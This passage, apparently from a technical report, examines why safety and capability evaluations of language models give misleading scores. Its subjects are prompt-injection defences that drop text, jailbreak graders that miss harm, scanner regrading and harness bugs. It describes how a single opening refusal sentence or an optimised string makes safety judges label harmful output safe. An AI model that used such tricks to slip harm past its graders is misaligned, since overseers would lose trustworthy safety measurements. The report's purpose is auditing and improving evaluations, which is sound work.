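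Song and colleagues also ran a different set of attacks in their own simulated environment, and 7 of 20 succeeded against an undefended DeepSeek Flash agent. The environments differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the near-zero results were evidently due in part to the choice of attacks, and not only to any resistance in the model. The tests that produced them look weak rather than faulty.

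Song and colleagues also handled their missing runs sensibly. Of the 97 runs planned in the second set, one hit a spending limit and three never started. They reported the success rate as a range, from 0% if all four had failed to 4.1% if all four had succeeded.

A model can also avoid following an instruction by discarding text that it should have used. *SecFid* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent translating customer reviews, one of which contains a planted command. The model might obey the command, translate it like any other sentence, or leave it out. An ordinary ASR counts the last two as equally secure, although leaving the command out damages the translation.

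To distinguish a model that treats planted text as data from one that discards it, Hermon and colleagues plant text that contains something the task needs. For example, the task might be to list every university mentioned in a document, and the planted text might ask which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys will answer "California", one that treats the question as data will add Stanford to its list, and one that discards the question will do neither. Hermon and colleagues measure security as the share of cases in which the model does not obey the planted text, and fidelity as the share in which it keeps the text's content.

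Across 1,168 examples, undefended Llama 3.1 8B had 50.9% security and 92.3% fidelity. SecAlign, a published defence that retrains the model, raised security to 99.3% but lowered fidelity to 73.9%. Defensive Tokens, a published defence that adds special tokens to the input, reached almost the same security, 98.1%, but lowered fidelity to 46.3%. On the 574 examples where the undefended model had obeyed the injection, the model with SecAlign processed the injected text properly in 54% of cases and dropped it in 37%. With Defensive Tokens, it processed the text properly in 27% and dropped it in 60%.

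Dropping suspicious text is sometimes the right policy. Hermon and colleagues point out that an agent that makes payments may do better to lose a sentence than to risk obeying it, whereas a translation service has to keep every sentence. But a near-zero attack success rate achieved by dropping text is weak evidence that the model can tell instructions from data.

Text of this kind also helps an evaluator partly check delivery when they can't inspect the model's input, as is often the case with commercial services. If Stanford appears in the list, the planted question must have reached the model. If neither Stanford nor California appears, the model may have discarded the question or never received it, and the evaluator can't tell which from the output alone.

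## Experiments on graders: how missed harm produces clean scores

Even if a payload reaches the model and the model obeys it, the attack counts as a success only if the grader detects the harm. Several research teams have compared graders' verdicts with people's and found that some graders missed most of the harmful responses.

### How graders reach a verdict

Rule-based graders search a response for fixed text. A common rule counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot help". Such rules take little compute and are consistent, but a model can refuse in words not on the list, or apologise and then comply. Safety classifiers are language models further trained only to label responses. LLM judges are ordinary chat models that receive the request, the response and grading instructions, and return a verdict.

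Classifiers and LLM judges often answer with one word. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, asked whether a response was harmful and compared the probabilities that the grader assigned to "Yes" and "No":

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}.$$

In effect, the grader flags a response when this value is above one half.

Gao tested four graders on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests and the answers that various models gave to them. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority verdict as correct. The rates that Gao reports for HarmBench's own classifier correspond to these counts:

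| | Grader's verdict: harmful | Grader's verdict: safe |
|---|---|---|
| People's verdict: harmful | 263 caught | 7 missed |
| People's verdict: safe | 52 false positives | 274 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, here 263/270, or 97%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 52/326, or 16%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, here 263/315, or 83%. Recall matters most when a suite produces a clean score, because a missed harmful response adds 0 to the score, just as a refusal does.

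### What low recall does to 600 prompts

Let $\theta$ be the true rate of harmful responses, $r$ the grader's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. The grader flags a share $r$ of the harmful responses and a share $f$ of the rest, so the observed rate is

$$q = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

An evaluator who knows $r$ and $f$ can solve this for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{r - f}.$$

Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges and estimates $r$ and $f$ from a separate set of human-labelled cases.

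Suppose a model responds harmfully to 10% of the 600 prompts in the 12-family suite, and the grader has a recall of 0.06 and no false positives. As with the partial fault considered earlier, the grader flags an average of only 3.6 of the 60 harmful responses, so the observed rate is 0.6%. The chance that it flags none is $0.994^{600}$, or about 3%.

If a grader flags 0 of 600 cases, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 0.5% on the rate of flagged harm. Dividing that by the grader's recall gives the limit on the true rate, which is 0.5% for a perfect grader but about 8% for one with a recall of 0.06, close to what Gao found for one grader. The last column below shows this calculation for all four graders, ignoring false positives.

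| Grader | Recall | False-positive rate | Highest true rate compatible with 0 out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 16.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, as LLM judge | 0.648 | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as LLM judge | 0.174 | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, as LLM judge | 0.059 | 0.6% | 8.4% |

These three judges are small open models, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better judges probably miss much less. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated graders can come close to human agreement, but also lists several known biases. The recall of 0.06 is therefore a reason to check graders before relying on them, but not an estimate of how a typical grader performs.

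A zero in the top two rows would also be odd because graders produce false positives. A classifier that flags 16% of harmless responses should flag about 96 out of 600 even if the model is perfectly safe. If it flags none, either it has stopped working or the responses are much easier to grade than HarmBench's. The second explanation is quite possible with a robust model, since few graders mistake a plain refusal for harm.

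### Exact zeros and low scores

A grader that fails outright returns exactly 0 in every family, but a poor grader rarely does. With a true rate of 10% and a recall of 0.06, each family of 50 prompts has a 74% chance of scoring 0. About nine of the twelve families would score 0, and most of the others would score 1 out of 50. Recall also varies between families, so the pattern of scores may reflect which kinds of harm the grader detects rather than which attacks work on the model.

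A grader can also work as designed and still miss an entire attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which a string-matching grader gave every model an ASR of 0 under one jailbreak, while another grader gave ASRs of up to 43%. Some of that 43% may be false positives, but an evaluator with only the first grader would have seen only zeros and no error messages.

The correction formula doesn't help when the observed rate $q$ is 0. If $f$ is also 0, the formula returns 0 for any recall $r$ above 0. For a dead grader, $r$ is 0 too, and the formula becomes 0/0. If $f$ is positive, the answer is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applied the correction to a language model's comparisons of peer reviews, sets negative answers to 0. In a safety suite, a clearly negative answer is worth investigating, because it suggests that the grader is behaving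 differently from when people checked it.

Nonzero scores are easier to correct, but the estimated true rate is unstable when $r$ and $f$ are close together. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the effect of errors in the grader's estimated accuracy grows in proportion to $1/(r-f)$. For Qwen2.5-3B, $r-f$ is about 0.05, so one extra flagged response out of 600 raises the estimated true rate by about 3 percentage points.

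### One sentence that lowers recall

Gao also took the harmful responses each grader had caught, added harmless text around them, and graded them again. A single sentence of refusal at the start changed the verdict to "safe" in 39% of cases for Phi-3.5-mini, 83% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen2.5-3B, though the last figure is based on only 16 responses, 14 of which changed. The refusal almost never changed the classifier's verdict. Two people read a sample of 80 responses whose verdicts had changed and found all of them still harmful. In two cases, the opening refusal had at first misled one of the readers too.

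This matters for uniform results because models have consistent styles. If the model under test tends to apologise before complying, such a judge will miss much of the harm in all twelve families, and the code will have no bug to find. A planted harmful output would reveal the problem if it started with an apology, but not if it went straight to the harmful content.

Gao used the classifier's weights to search for strings of characters that would make it return "safe", and succeeded for 21 of 30 harmful responses. Ordinary responses are unlikely to contain such strings, so this mainly matters when someone is trying to manipulate the score.

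### The coin-flip audit

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers usually validate graders on text unlike the text that attacks produce. Attacks can distort a model's output, and each model has its own style. To measure the effect, they sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both directly and with four kinds of attack.

People labelled 6,642 outputs that the StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful, using a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance) on which 3 or higher counted as harmful. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, though it swaps the matching percentages. By these counts, more than three quarters of the flagged outputs were harmless. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves. Outside labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the rest, and the researchers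 agreed with 95% of the 90 assignments they reviewed.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other graders on 2,746 of the outputs, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time on those of the much larger Gemma-27B. Accuracy also varied with the attack, the category of harm and the individual request. Changing the threshold for a "harmful" verdict did not solve the problem. The probability that a grader called JailJudge would rank a harmful Llama output above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

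In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier was right 90% of the time. Much of the gap between that result and the audit's "coin flip" accuracy probably comes from the choice of outputs. StrongREJECT had already wrongly scored every harmless output in the audit as harmful, so the sample had many hard cases and few of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The "coin flip" description applies to these graders' accuracy on such cases, not on everything an attack produces.

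People labelled only flagged outputs in the audit, because labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The audit is therefore good evidence that graders exaggerate the success of some attacks, but weak evidence about how much harm they miss. If a suite scored 0 out of 600, this method would give people no outputs to label, so it could not reveal any missed harm.

Most of its remedies also address exaggeration. Schwinn and colleagues advise collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first, and multiplying the ASR by the grader's precision. After this correction, the attack with the highest reported ASR on one model had the lowest ASR. Gao recommends the same multiplication for the HarmBench classifier but points out that it does not fix low recall. Multiplying a score of 0 by any precision still gives 0. Precision also depends on how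 common harm is. The classifier's 83% precision was measured on a sample where 45% of responses were harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, it would be only 24% if 5% were harmful.

Two datasets from the audit are more useful for checking a clean result. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which graders were most often right, and their average accuracy on these is 70%, up from under 60% before the selection. JudgeStressTest contains 971 human-labelled outputs that most of the graders got wrong, so an evaluator can use its harmful examples as difficult positive controls.

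### Swapping the grader in a vulnerability scanner

An evaluator can regrade a model's saved outputs with a different grader. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the score must come from the grading. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) did this with Garak, a widely used open-source program that attacks a language model and reports an ASR for each type of attack. They ran 25 attack categories against three models, which produced about 23,000 responses. They scored each response with both Garak's default graders, which are mostly rule-based, and an LLM judge based on Grok 4.1.

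For $N$ responses, the disagreement rate is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{E_1(x_i, y_i) \neq E_2(x_i, y_i)\},$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two graders' verdicts on response $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$. The two ASRs can differ by at most $D$, and may differ by less because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. In 22 of the 25 categories, $D$ was above 5%, and in six it was above 50%. It ranged from 1.3% in a category called Continuation to 97% in one called Misleading.

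Disagreement between graders does not show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a verifier. It graded the same responses through a series of checks, without access to the other verdicts. In the 22 unstable categories, the default graders agreed with the verifier 72% of the time, and the Grok judge agreed with it 89% of the time. The default grader agreed with it on only 2% of responses in the Misleading category and 21% in a category of requests for malware. But the default graders did better than Grok in four categories, so Erez and colleagues suggest choosing the grader separately for each category. Replacing 17 default graders gave slightly higher accuracy than replacing them all.

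The accuracy figures depend on how accurate the verifier is. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93%. Of the verifier's 14 errors, 10 were false positives and 4 were missed attacks. This agreement supports the overall ranking of the graders, but 200 responses across 25 categories are too few to establish the verifier's recall in any one category.

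Regrading a suite with suspiciously clean scores is cheap, at about $5 per scan in this experiment. If a new grader flags even a few of the 600 saved responses, someone can read them and determine whether the original grader missed harm.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for drawing conclusions from a difference between ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. They criticise a study that compared one jailbreak's success rate with a single attempt per request (31%) to another's rate of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (89%). An attack that works 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison is weak evidence of which jailbreak is better.

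The other condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately estimate the quantity it is meant to measure. Prompts as well as graders can violate this condition. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps, so an innocent answer could be counted as a successful attack.

Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a grader can make equally safe systems look different. In their example, attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a recall of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

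$$0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.46, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60.$$

Equal accuracy is therefore not enough. In one real case, the choice of grader reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based grader gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

They recommend measuring the grader's performance separately for each system and each attack. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* similarly notes that the correction formula can introduce bias if an evaluator measures $r$ and $f$ on one model and applies them to another.

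This weakens a control described earlier, the model known to comply. If that model gives blunt, detailed answers and the grader flags them, the grader has good recall on such answers. The model under test may comply more cautiously, with warnings and partial instructions, and the grader may miss those answers. The control still detects a grader that doesn't work at all, but it is less useful for detecting one that misses only some kinds of harmful answers.

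Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to estimate such differences. Their framework, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, fits one statistical model to human and automated grades together. For yes-or-no verdicts, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{flag})}{1-P(\text{flag})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{grader, model}}.$$

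The second term measures how strict each grader is overall, the third how often graders flag each model, and the last whether a grader treats one model's outputs unusually. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term. Unlike a single agreement score, the method can distinguish random disagreement from systematic bias. Systematic bias is common. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 language models score 2,904 records of coding agents' work and found that some consistently scored more severely than others.

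Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated grades, so its performance on real safety tests is still unknown. It also needs grades that vary. If people and the automated grader both mark every response safe, the data contain no information about recall.

### Which responses people should read

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, though its guide does not cover adversarial testing. In a clean safety suite, such a sample consists mostly of refusals. High agreement on refusals shows that the grader has a low false-positive rate, but it barely measures recall, the share of harmful responses the grader catches.

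Reading responses at random is still an efficient way to discover that a grader is missing many harmful ones. In the example with a 10% true rate and a recall of 0.06, about 56 harmful responses remain among those marked safe. Someone who reads 30 randomly chosen responses from the ones marked safe has only about a 5% chance of finding no harm. But if the true rate is 1% and the grader misses all six harmful responses, a random sample of 100 out of 600 will contain none of them about a third of the time.

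Reading borderline cases can find rarer errors. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* used an LLM judge with separate labels for safe responses, harmful responses, and unclear refusals, which neither refuse clearly nor give direct harmful help. Its author reviewed 100 random verdicts by hand. He also recommends a second audit that oversamples cases near the boundary between safe responses and unclear refusals, but does not report doing one. The results depend heavily on that boundary. For Gemma 3N, 5.4% of responses were harmful, but counting unclear refusals as failures raised the rate to 19.5%.

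When the grader provides a probability such as $p_{\text{harm}}$, an evaluator can sort the 600 responses by it and read the highest ones first, even if all are below the threshold. This finds harmful responses that were given intermediate probabilities but misses those given very low ones, as may happen when a response opens with an apology, so the evaluator still needs to read a random sample.

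### What a second grader adds

Adding another grader is a common remedy, and it can help if the graders miss different responses. If two graders each have a recall of 65% and their misses are independent, flagging a response when either grader flags it raises recall to $1 - 0.35^2$, or about 88%. If both miss the same responses, recall stays at 65%.

Graders seem to misjudge the same outputs. Schwinn and colleagues took the outputs that three of their four graders had all misjudged and measured the fourth's accuracy on them. If the graders' errors were independent, it should have stayed just above 50%, but it fell as low as 17%. For some requests, the graders were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that research on LLM judges has focused more on whether their verdicts are consistent than on whether they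 measure the right thing.

Graders can also agree often simply because harm is rare or they seldom flag it. If two graders each have a recall of 0.06, no false positives and independent misses, and a model's true rate of harmful responses is 10%, they agree on 98.9% of responses while each misses 94% of the harm. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.05 in this case, so it is a much better warning sign. However, kappa is undefined if neither grader flags anything.

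Majority voting can cause graders to miss more harm. If three graders each have a recall of 0.06 and err independently, the chance that at least two flag a given harmful response is about 1%. Erez and colleagues tested much better graders and found that a majority vote of three LLM judges was 88.1% accurate, slightly below the best single judge at 89.3%. If a suite's results look too clean, it makes more sense to have a person read every response that any grader flags.

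The second grader should be a different type from the first, for example a trained classifier alongside an LLM judge, and evaluators should test both on the same planted harmful outputs to see whether they miss the same ones. Even then, a second grader cannot reveal faults earlier in the pipeline, such as a harness that stores empty responses.

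## Audits that recomputed published scores

Regrading saved outputs with a different grader shows how much that one step of the pipeline affects the score. Auditors can vary any other step in the same way. Several did so in 2026 for published benchmarks and leaderboards, and some of the scores changed by tens of percentage points. The audited benchmarks measure capability, so a lost answer lowers the score instead of making the model look safer.

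### Re-scoring and re-generation

Berriche and colleagues distinguish two kinds of comparison. Let $G$ be the stored outputs of a model, $E$ the rule that extracts and scores answers, and $A$ the aggregation. Re-scoring keeps the outputs and replaces the rule with another one, $E'$. Re-generation changes the prompt or an inference setting and runs the model again, which produces new outputs $G'$:

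$$\Delta_{\text{re-scoring}} = A(E'(G)) - A(E(G)), \qquad \Delta_{\text{re-generation}} = A(E(G')) - A(E(G)).$$

Re-scoring keeps the model's outputs fixed, so any difference in the score comes from the new rule. Re-generation is less precise, because outputs can vary by chance and a company may have changed the model behind the same name. But only re-generation can measure a fault at or before inference. For example, if a harness stored an empty string, no scoring rule can recover what the model would have written.

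Berriche and colleagues applied both methods to eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 10 models and 48,662 questions in 23 tasks. They identified 15 kinds of failure and checked each benchmark for every kind. They found failures in 34 of these 120 checks, including at least two for every benchmark. When they reran the benchmarks with consistent settings, nine of the 10 models moved three or more places in the ranking on at least one benchmark.

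The largest inference failure came from the newline stop sequence described earlier, which is part of RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The stop sequence is harmless for a model that replies with a single letter, but it cut off Qwen3.6 in the middle of its reasoning, and the model scored exactly 0.0% on all five of the benchmark's tasks.

To fix this, Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, raised the output limit from 100 tokens to 2,048, and deleted the reasoning before looking for an answer. Qwen3.6 then scored between 81.4% and 90.1% on the five tasks, averaging 85.9%. The gain came from the three changes together. Even without the stop sequence, the model might have reached the old 100-token limit before answering.

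An extraction failure on the same benchmark affected Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity. The model often gave the right letter and then kept writing. RedSage-Bench's software scores each answer in several ways, none of them marked as official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer exactly, and 80.0% on the same outputs when only the beginning had to match.

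The clearest denominator failure was in a CTI-Bench task that asks models to classify software vulnerabilities. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The released scoring rule ignores unreadable answers, so it scored Gemma-4 at 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. Re-scoring exposed the fault, but neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability, because most of the stored outputs contained no answer. A useful score required new outputs, and with standardised prompts and settings Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

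The choice of extraction rule changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change among the eight affected models was only 1.3 points.

### How many witnesses are 23 tasks?

The argument that a clean sweep suggests a fault depends on how independent the test families are. A result from Berriche and colleagues seems relevant. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. In their table of 23 tasks and 10 models, one pattern accounted for 95.25% of the variance. They conclude that most of the tasks measure the same thing, overall model strength.

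If that is right, the 23 tasks are worth little more than one. Suppose that every pair of tasks has the same correlation $\rho$ across models. The first component's share of the variance is then $(1 + 22\rho)/23$. Setting this to 0.9525 gives a $\rho$ of about 0.95, and the equivalent number of independent tasks is

$$\frac{23}{1 + 22\rho} \approx 1.05.$$

In the earlier calculation for the 12-family safety suite, the probability that a fault remained after a sweep found none was 33% if the families were independent, but only 7% if they were perfectly correlated.

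However, the published task scores don't fit this interpretation. Across the 10 models, standardised scores on CTI-Bench's vulnerability classification task correlate at about −0.07 with those on a set of true-or-false questions about vulnerability records. Even tasks with nearly the same content can rank the models differently. Two benchmarks both ask models to identify the group behind an attack, but their rankings agree at only 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical.

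The 95.25% probably shows mainly that the same tasks are hard for all the models. Berriche and colleagues standardised the columns of their table, and each column is a model, so the analysis compares how the models' scores rise and fall from task to task. These patterns are bound to be similar if some tasks are hard for every model. For example, all 10 models scored between 0% and 8.3% on CTI-Bench's task of extracting attack techniques from reports, and between 85% and 96% on the CyberMetric benchmark. The 95.25% is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that passes one task will pass the others.

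An evaluator who wants to know how many independent measurements a suite contains should run it on several models and calculate the correlations between families, rather than just count the families. A shared fault can itself create a correlation. Qwen3.6's five zeros on RedSage-Bench, for example, all had the same cause.

### The agent that was graded half the time

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) is a public project that compares AI agents using a shared harness, which its developers built partly to eliminate common implementation bugs. It covers both models and scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited HAL using only published files, without running any agents, and found three errors. Liu also found a fourth error in another benchmark's re-grading software.

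The most serious error affected the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier. HAL ran nine models with both Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose scaffold. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower, so its flexibility appeared to hurt its performance substantially.

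τ-bench grades an episode only when it formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist often did neither. It finished its work, sent a closing message and exited, and the customer usually had no chance to reply. The grader never ran, and HAL stored the episode as a failure. The grader had run in 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's.

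Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and graded every episode under τ-bench's own rule. Generalist's overall accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
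| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

Most of the improvement from the correction comes from tasks where the reference solution only looks things up, so an unchanged database counts as a pass. This rule is lenient, and an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. But the comparison between scaffolds is fair because the same rule already applied to Tool-Calling. Scores also rose from 28% to 33% on tasks that require a change to the database, and in all 23 newly passing episodes on those tasks, the agent had made the required change itself.

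The audit establishes that the published gap came from the grader failing to run. The corrected scores are still a poor measure of the agents' ability, because 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems in their grading or instructions, according to HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)*.

Liu also corrected the audit. An earlier version counted an episode as graded only if the grader's actions appeared at the end of the record, so it missed 73 Generalist episodes in which those actions were in the middle.

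When τ-bench's grader carries out the reference solution, the environment adds the grader's actions to the same list as the agent's, and HAL mistakenly saved the whole list as the agent's work. The grader's actions appear in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, yet the record shows a complete correct solution. Anyone using such a record to check a suspicious score would be misled.

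The remaining HAL error inflated costs because the harness logged some model calls twice, once for an outer piece of software and once for the call inside it, and added both. The reported cost was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 actually cost $74.99. Both prices are plausible, so the error would be hard to spot from the listed price alone.

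HAL's maintainers reproduced all three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but as of 3 November 2026 they had not corrected the published numbers. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, they had already removed a third scaffold in December 2025, after discovering on their own that its worked examples contained tasks from the test.

### When re-scoring goes wrong

Re-scoring can have faults of its own. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command that grades old trajectories with new code. The command determines whether the agent ran in "solo" mode by checking for one particular agent name, but four saved files from the telecoms tasks came from a solo agent with a slightly different name.

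For the four files without the recognised agent name, the replay command built an environment that lacked the customer-side tools, so the saved actions that used those tools failed. The software issued a warning for each failure but no error message, and it still printed a score at the end. The scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the recognised name kept its original score, which points to the name check as the cause.

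Regrading can change how models rank, even when it is done correctly. When τ²-bench's developers fixed the grading of its banking tasks, they announced the change and published scores from before and after. One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Anyone who compares two scores therefore needs to know whether the same version of the grader produced them. As a minimum check on a regrade, an auditor can first run the old grader on the saved outputs and confirm that it reproduces the published scores. Liu did this for HAL, and the grader's results matched the recorded ones in all 1,951 graded episodes.

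### Blank answers

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 models analyse language and literature. In the main run, 41 of 4,012 answers were blank, and the human assessors gave them all zero. In a second run with reworded questions, 860 of 36,227 answers failed and also received zero.

Most of the failures in the second run came from one model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning. Its 757 failed records contained token numbers but no readable text, and they made up 35.5% of its answers. The model scored 19.3% with the failures included and 29.8% without them. The version without extended reasoning had seemed clearly better, at 27.9%, but it scored 28.3% on the questions that the reasoning version answered, slightly lower than the reasoning version did.

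The same failures would have improved the model's score on a test that only counts harmful responses. Suppose that 20% of Ministral Reasoning's readable responses are harmful. Because a third of its responses were unreadable, a harness that counts unreadable responses as safe would report a rate of about 13%. The model would appear safer, and the rate would be plausible enough not to look like an error.

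The logs show that a safety filter blocked the answer in another 47 failures, all from Claude Fable 5. In a safety test, one could reasonably count these as successes for the whole product, though not for the model. Ministral's unreadable records are invalid runs under any definition. The harness therefore has to record why each answer is missing. Foster and colleagues couldn't explain six blank answers from Claude Fable 5 in the main run because the records don't include a reason.

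### Auditing the files before anyone runs the test

An audit can also check a benchmark's files for contradictions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, a tool that does this with language models. For each task, a model works through the instructions, the reference solution, the grading script and the description of the software environment, looking for places where they disagree. It lists each problem with the lines of code that support it, and a person then has to decide which problems are real.

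BenchGuard helped find 12 developer-confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks. One task required the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grading script checked for the drugs' ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Several rounds of human review had missed this mismatch.

The accuracy of the audits is easier to judge on BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, because experts had revised it independently. Tu and colleagues divided the experts' revisions into 24 issues. Between them, five auditing models identified 20 of these (83.3%), while the best single model identified 13 (54.2%). Running all five audits on 50 tasks cost $14.38.

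Of their 383 findings, 272 matched none of the issues the experts had identified. Most of these were general complaints or defensible choices, but 24 looked like real contradictions. Those 24 involved only five tasks, because several models had reported the same contradictions. In one task, the grading code removed minus signs from answers. Sorting through all 272 findings took less than an hour, so BenchGuard is practical for a team that treats its output as a list of things to check.

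Reading the files can't replace recomputing scores. Of the 24 BIXBench issues, 21 concerned vague or incomplete instructions. The faults in RedSage-Bench and HAL appeared only when otherwise sensible code ran with a particular model or scaffold. For example, a stop sequence can look harmless in the code but cause a fault when a model writes a newline in the wrong place. Tu and colleagues also leave interactive tests with tools, such as τ-bench, for future work.

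### Varied results do not clear a pipeline

An auditor looking for suspiciously uniform scores would have found few of these faults. The exception is the fault behind Qwen3.6's five scores of 0.0%. Other faults depended on how each model behaved, so they produced different scores for different models.

CyberMetric's prompt asked for answers in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the chosen letter. Because of this wording, two of the 10 models mostly returned nothing, one copied the "X", and one continued the instructions. These four models scored 1.0%, 4.0%, 17.2% and 19.2%. With a clearer prompt and standardised settings, they all scored at least 85%. A reader who saw only the original scores might have concluded that the four models were weak and varied in ability.

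A total failure doesn't always produce a score of zero. On SecEval, an output limit made every request to GPT-5.4 fail, but the model still scored 0.3% because a few letters in the error messages happened to match the correct answers. With valid requests, it scored 81.4%.

A fault can also leave a regular pattern in an unpublished number. Many of HAL's reported costs were exactly twice the true cost, but readers saw only the reported figures. The grader had scored only 51% of Generalist's episodes, which would have been an obvious warning if reported beside the accuracy. Liu calls the share of episodes graded the "graded fraction" and recommends reporting it with every score.

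For a safety suite, the graded fraction $g$ limits how much harm the harness can report. If it counts ungraded episodes as safe,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reported}} = g \times \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{graded}}.$$

Suppose the 12 families have true attack success rates between 4% and 20%, and the grader scores a random half of the episodes. The reported rates will be between roughly 2% and 10%. These rates are believable, they differ between families, and the harder attacks still succeed more often, so the test for uniformity would not detect the problem.

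The positive control suggested earlier could miss this fault too. It uses a model that complies with about 80% of harmful requests, with five prompts in each family, and checks that every family contains some harm. If the harness grades only half of the episodes, it will report harm for 40% of prompts. The chance that all 12 families still contain at least one harmful verdict is

$$(1 - 0.6^5)^{12} \approx 38\%.$$

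The total count is much more informative. A working harness should flag about 48 of the 60 prompts and the faulty one about 24, a difference far too large to be due to chance. An evaluator should therefore compare the number of harmful verdicts with the number expected, not just check that there are some. This comparison won't reveal a fault that depends on the behaviour of the model under test, as HAL's did, so the evaluator also needs the graded fraction for that model.

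Uniformly clean results are therefore a reason to look for a fault. Varied results rule out little more than a fault that makes every family look perfect, so it is still worth looking for others.

### Why the audits don't give a fault rate

The audits can't provide the prior for the probability calculation, which is the share of pipelines that contain such faults. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because its faults are unusually easy to observe. They also built their list of 15 failures from what they found in the same eight benchmarks, so every failure on the list was certain to occur at least once. The 34 positive combinations out of 120 are therefore not an estimate of how common these failures are elsewhere.

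Liu examined two leaderboards and expects similar errors in others because many pipelines have the same structure. This is a reasonable inference, but Liu didn't check the other leaderboards. Published audits may overstate how common errors are, since an audit that finds none makes a less interesting paper. They may also understate it, because auditors can only recompute scores if developers release their outputs, and developers who do so may be more careful than most.

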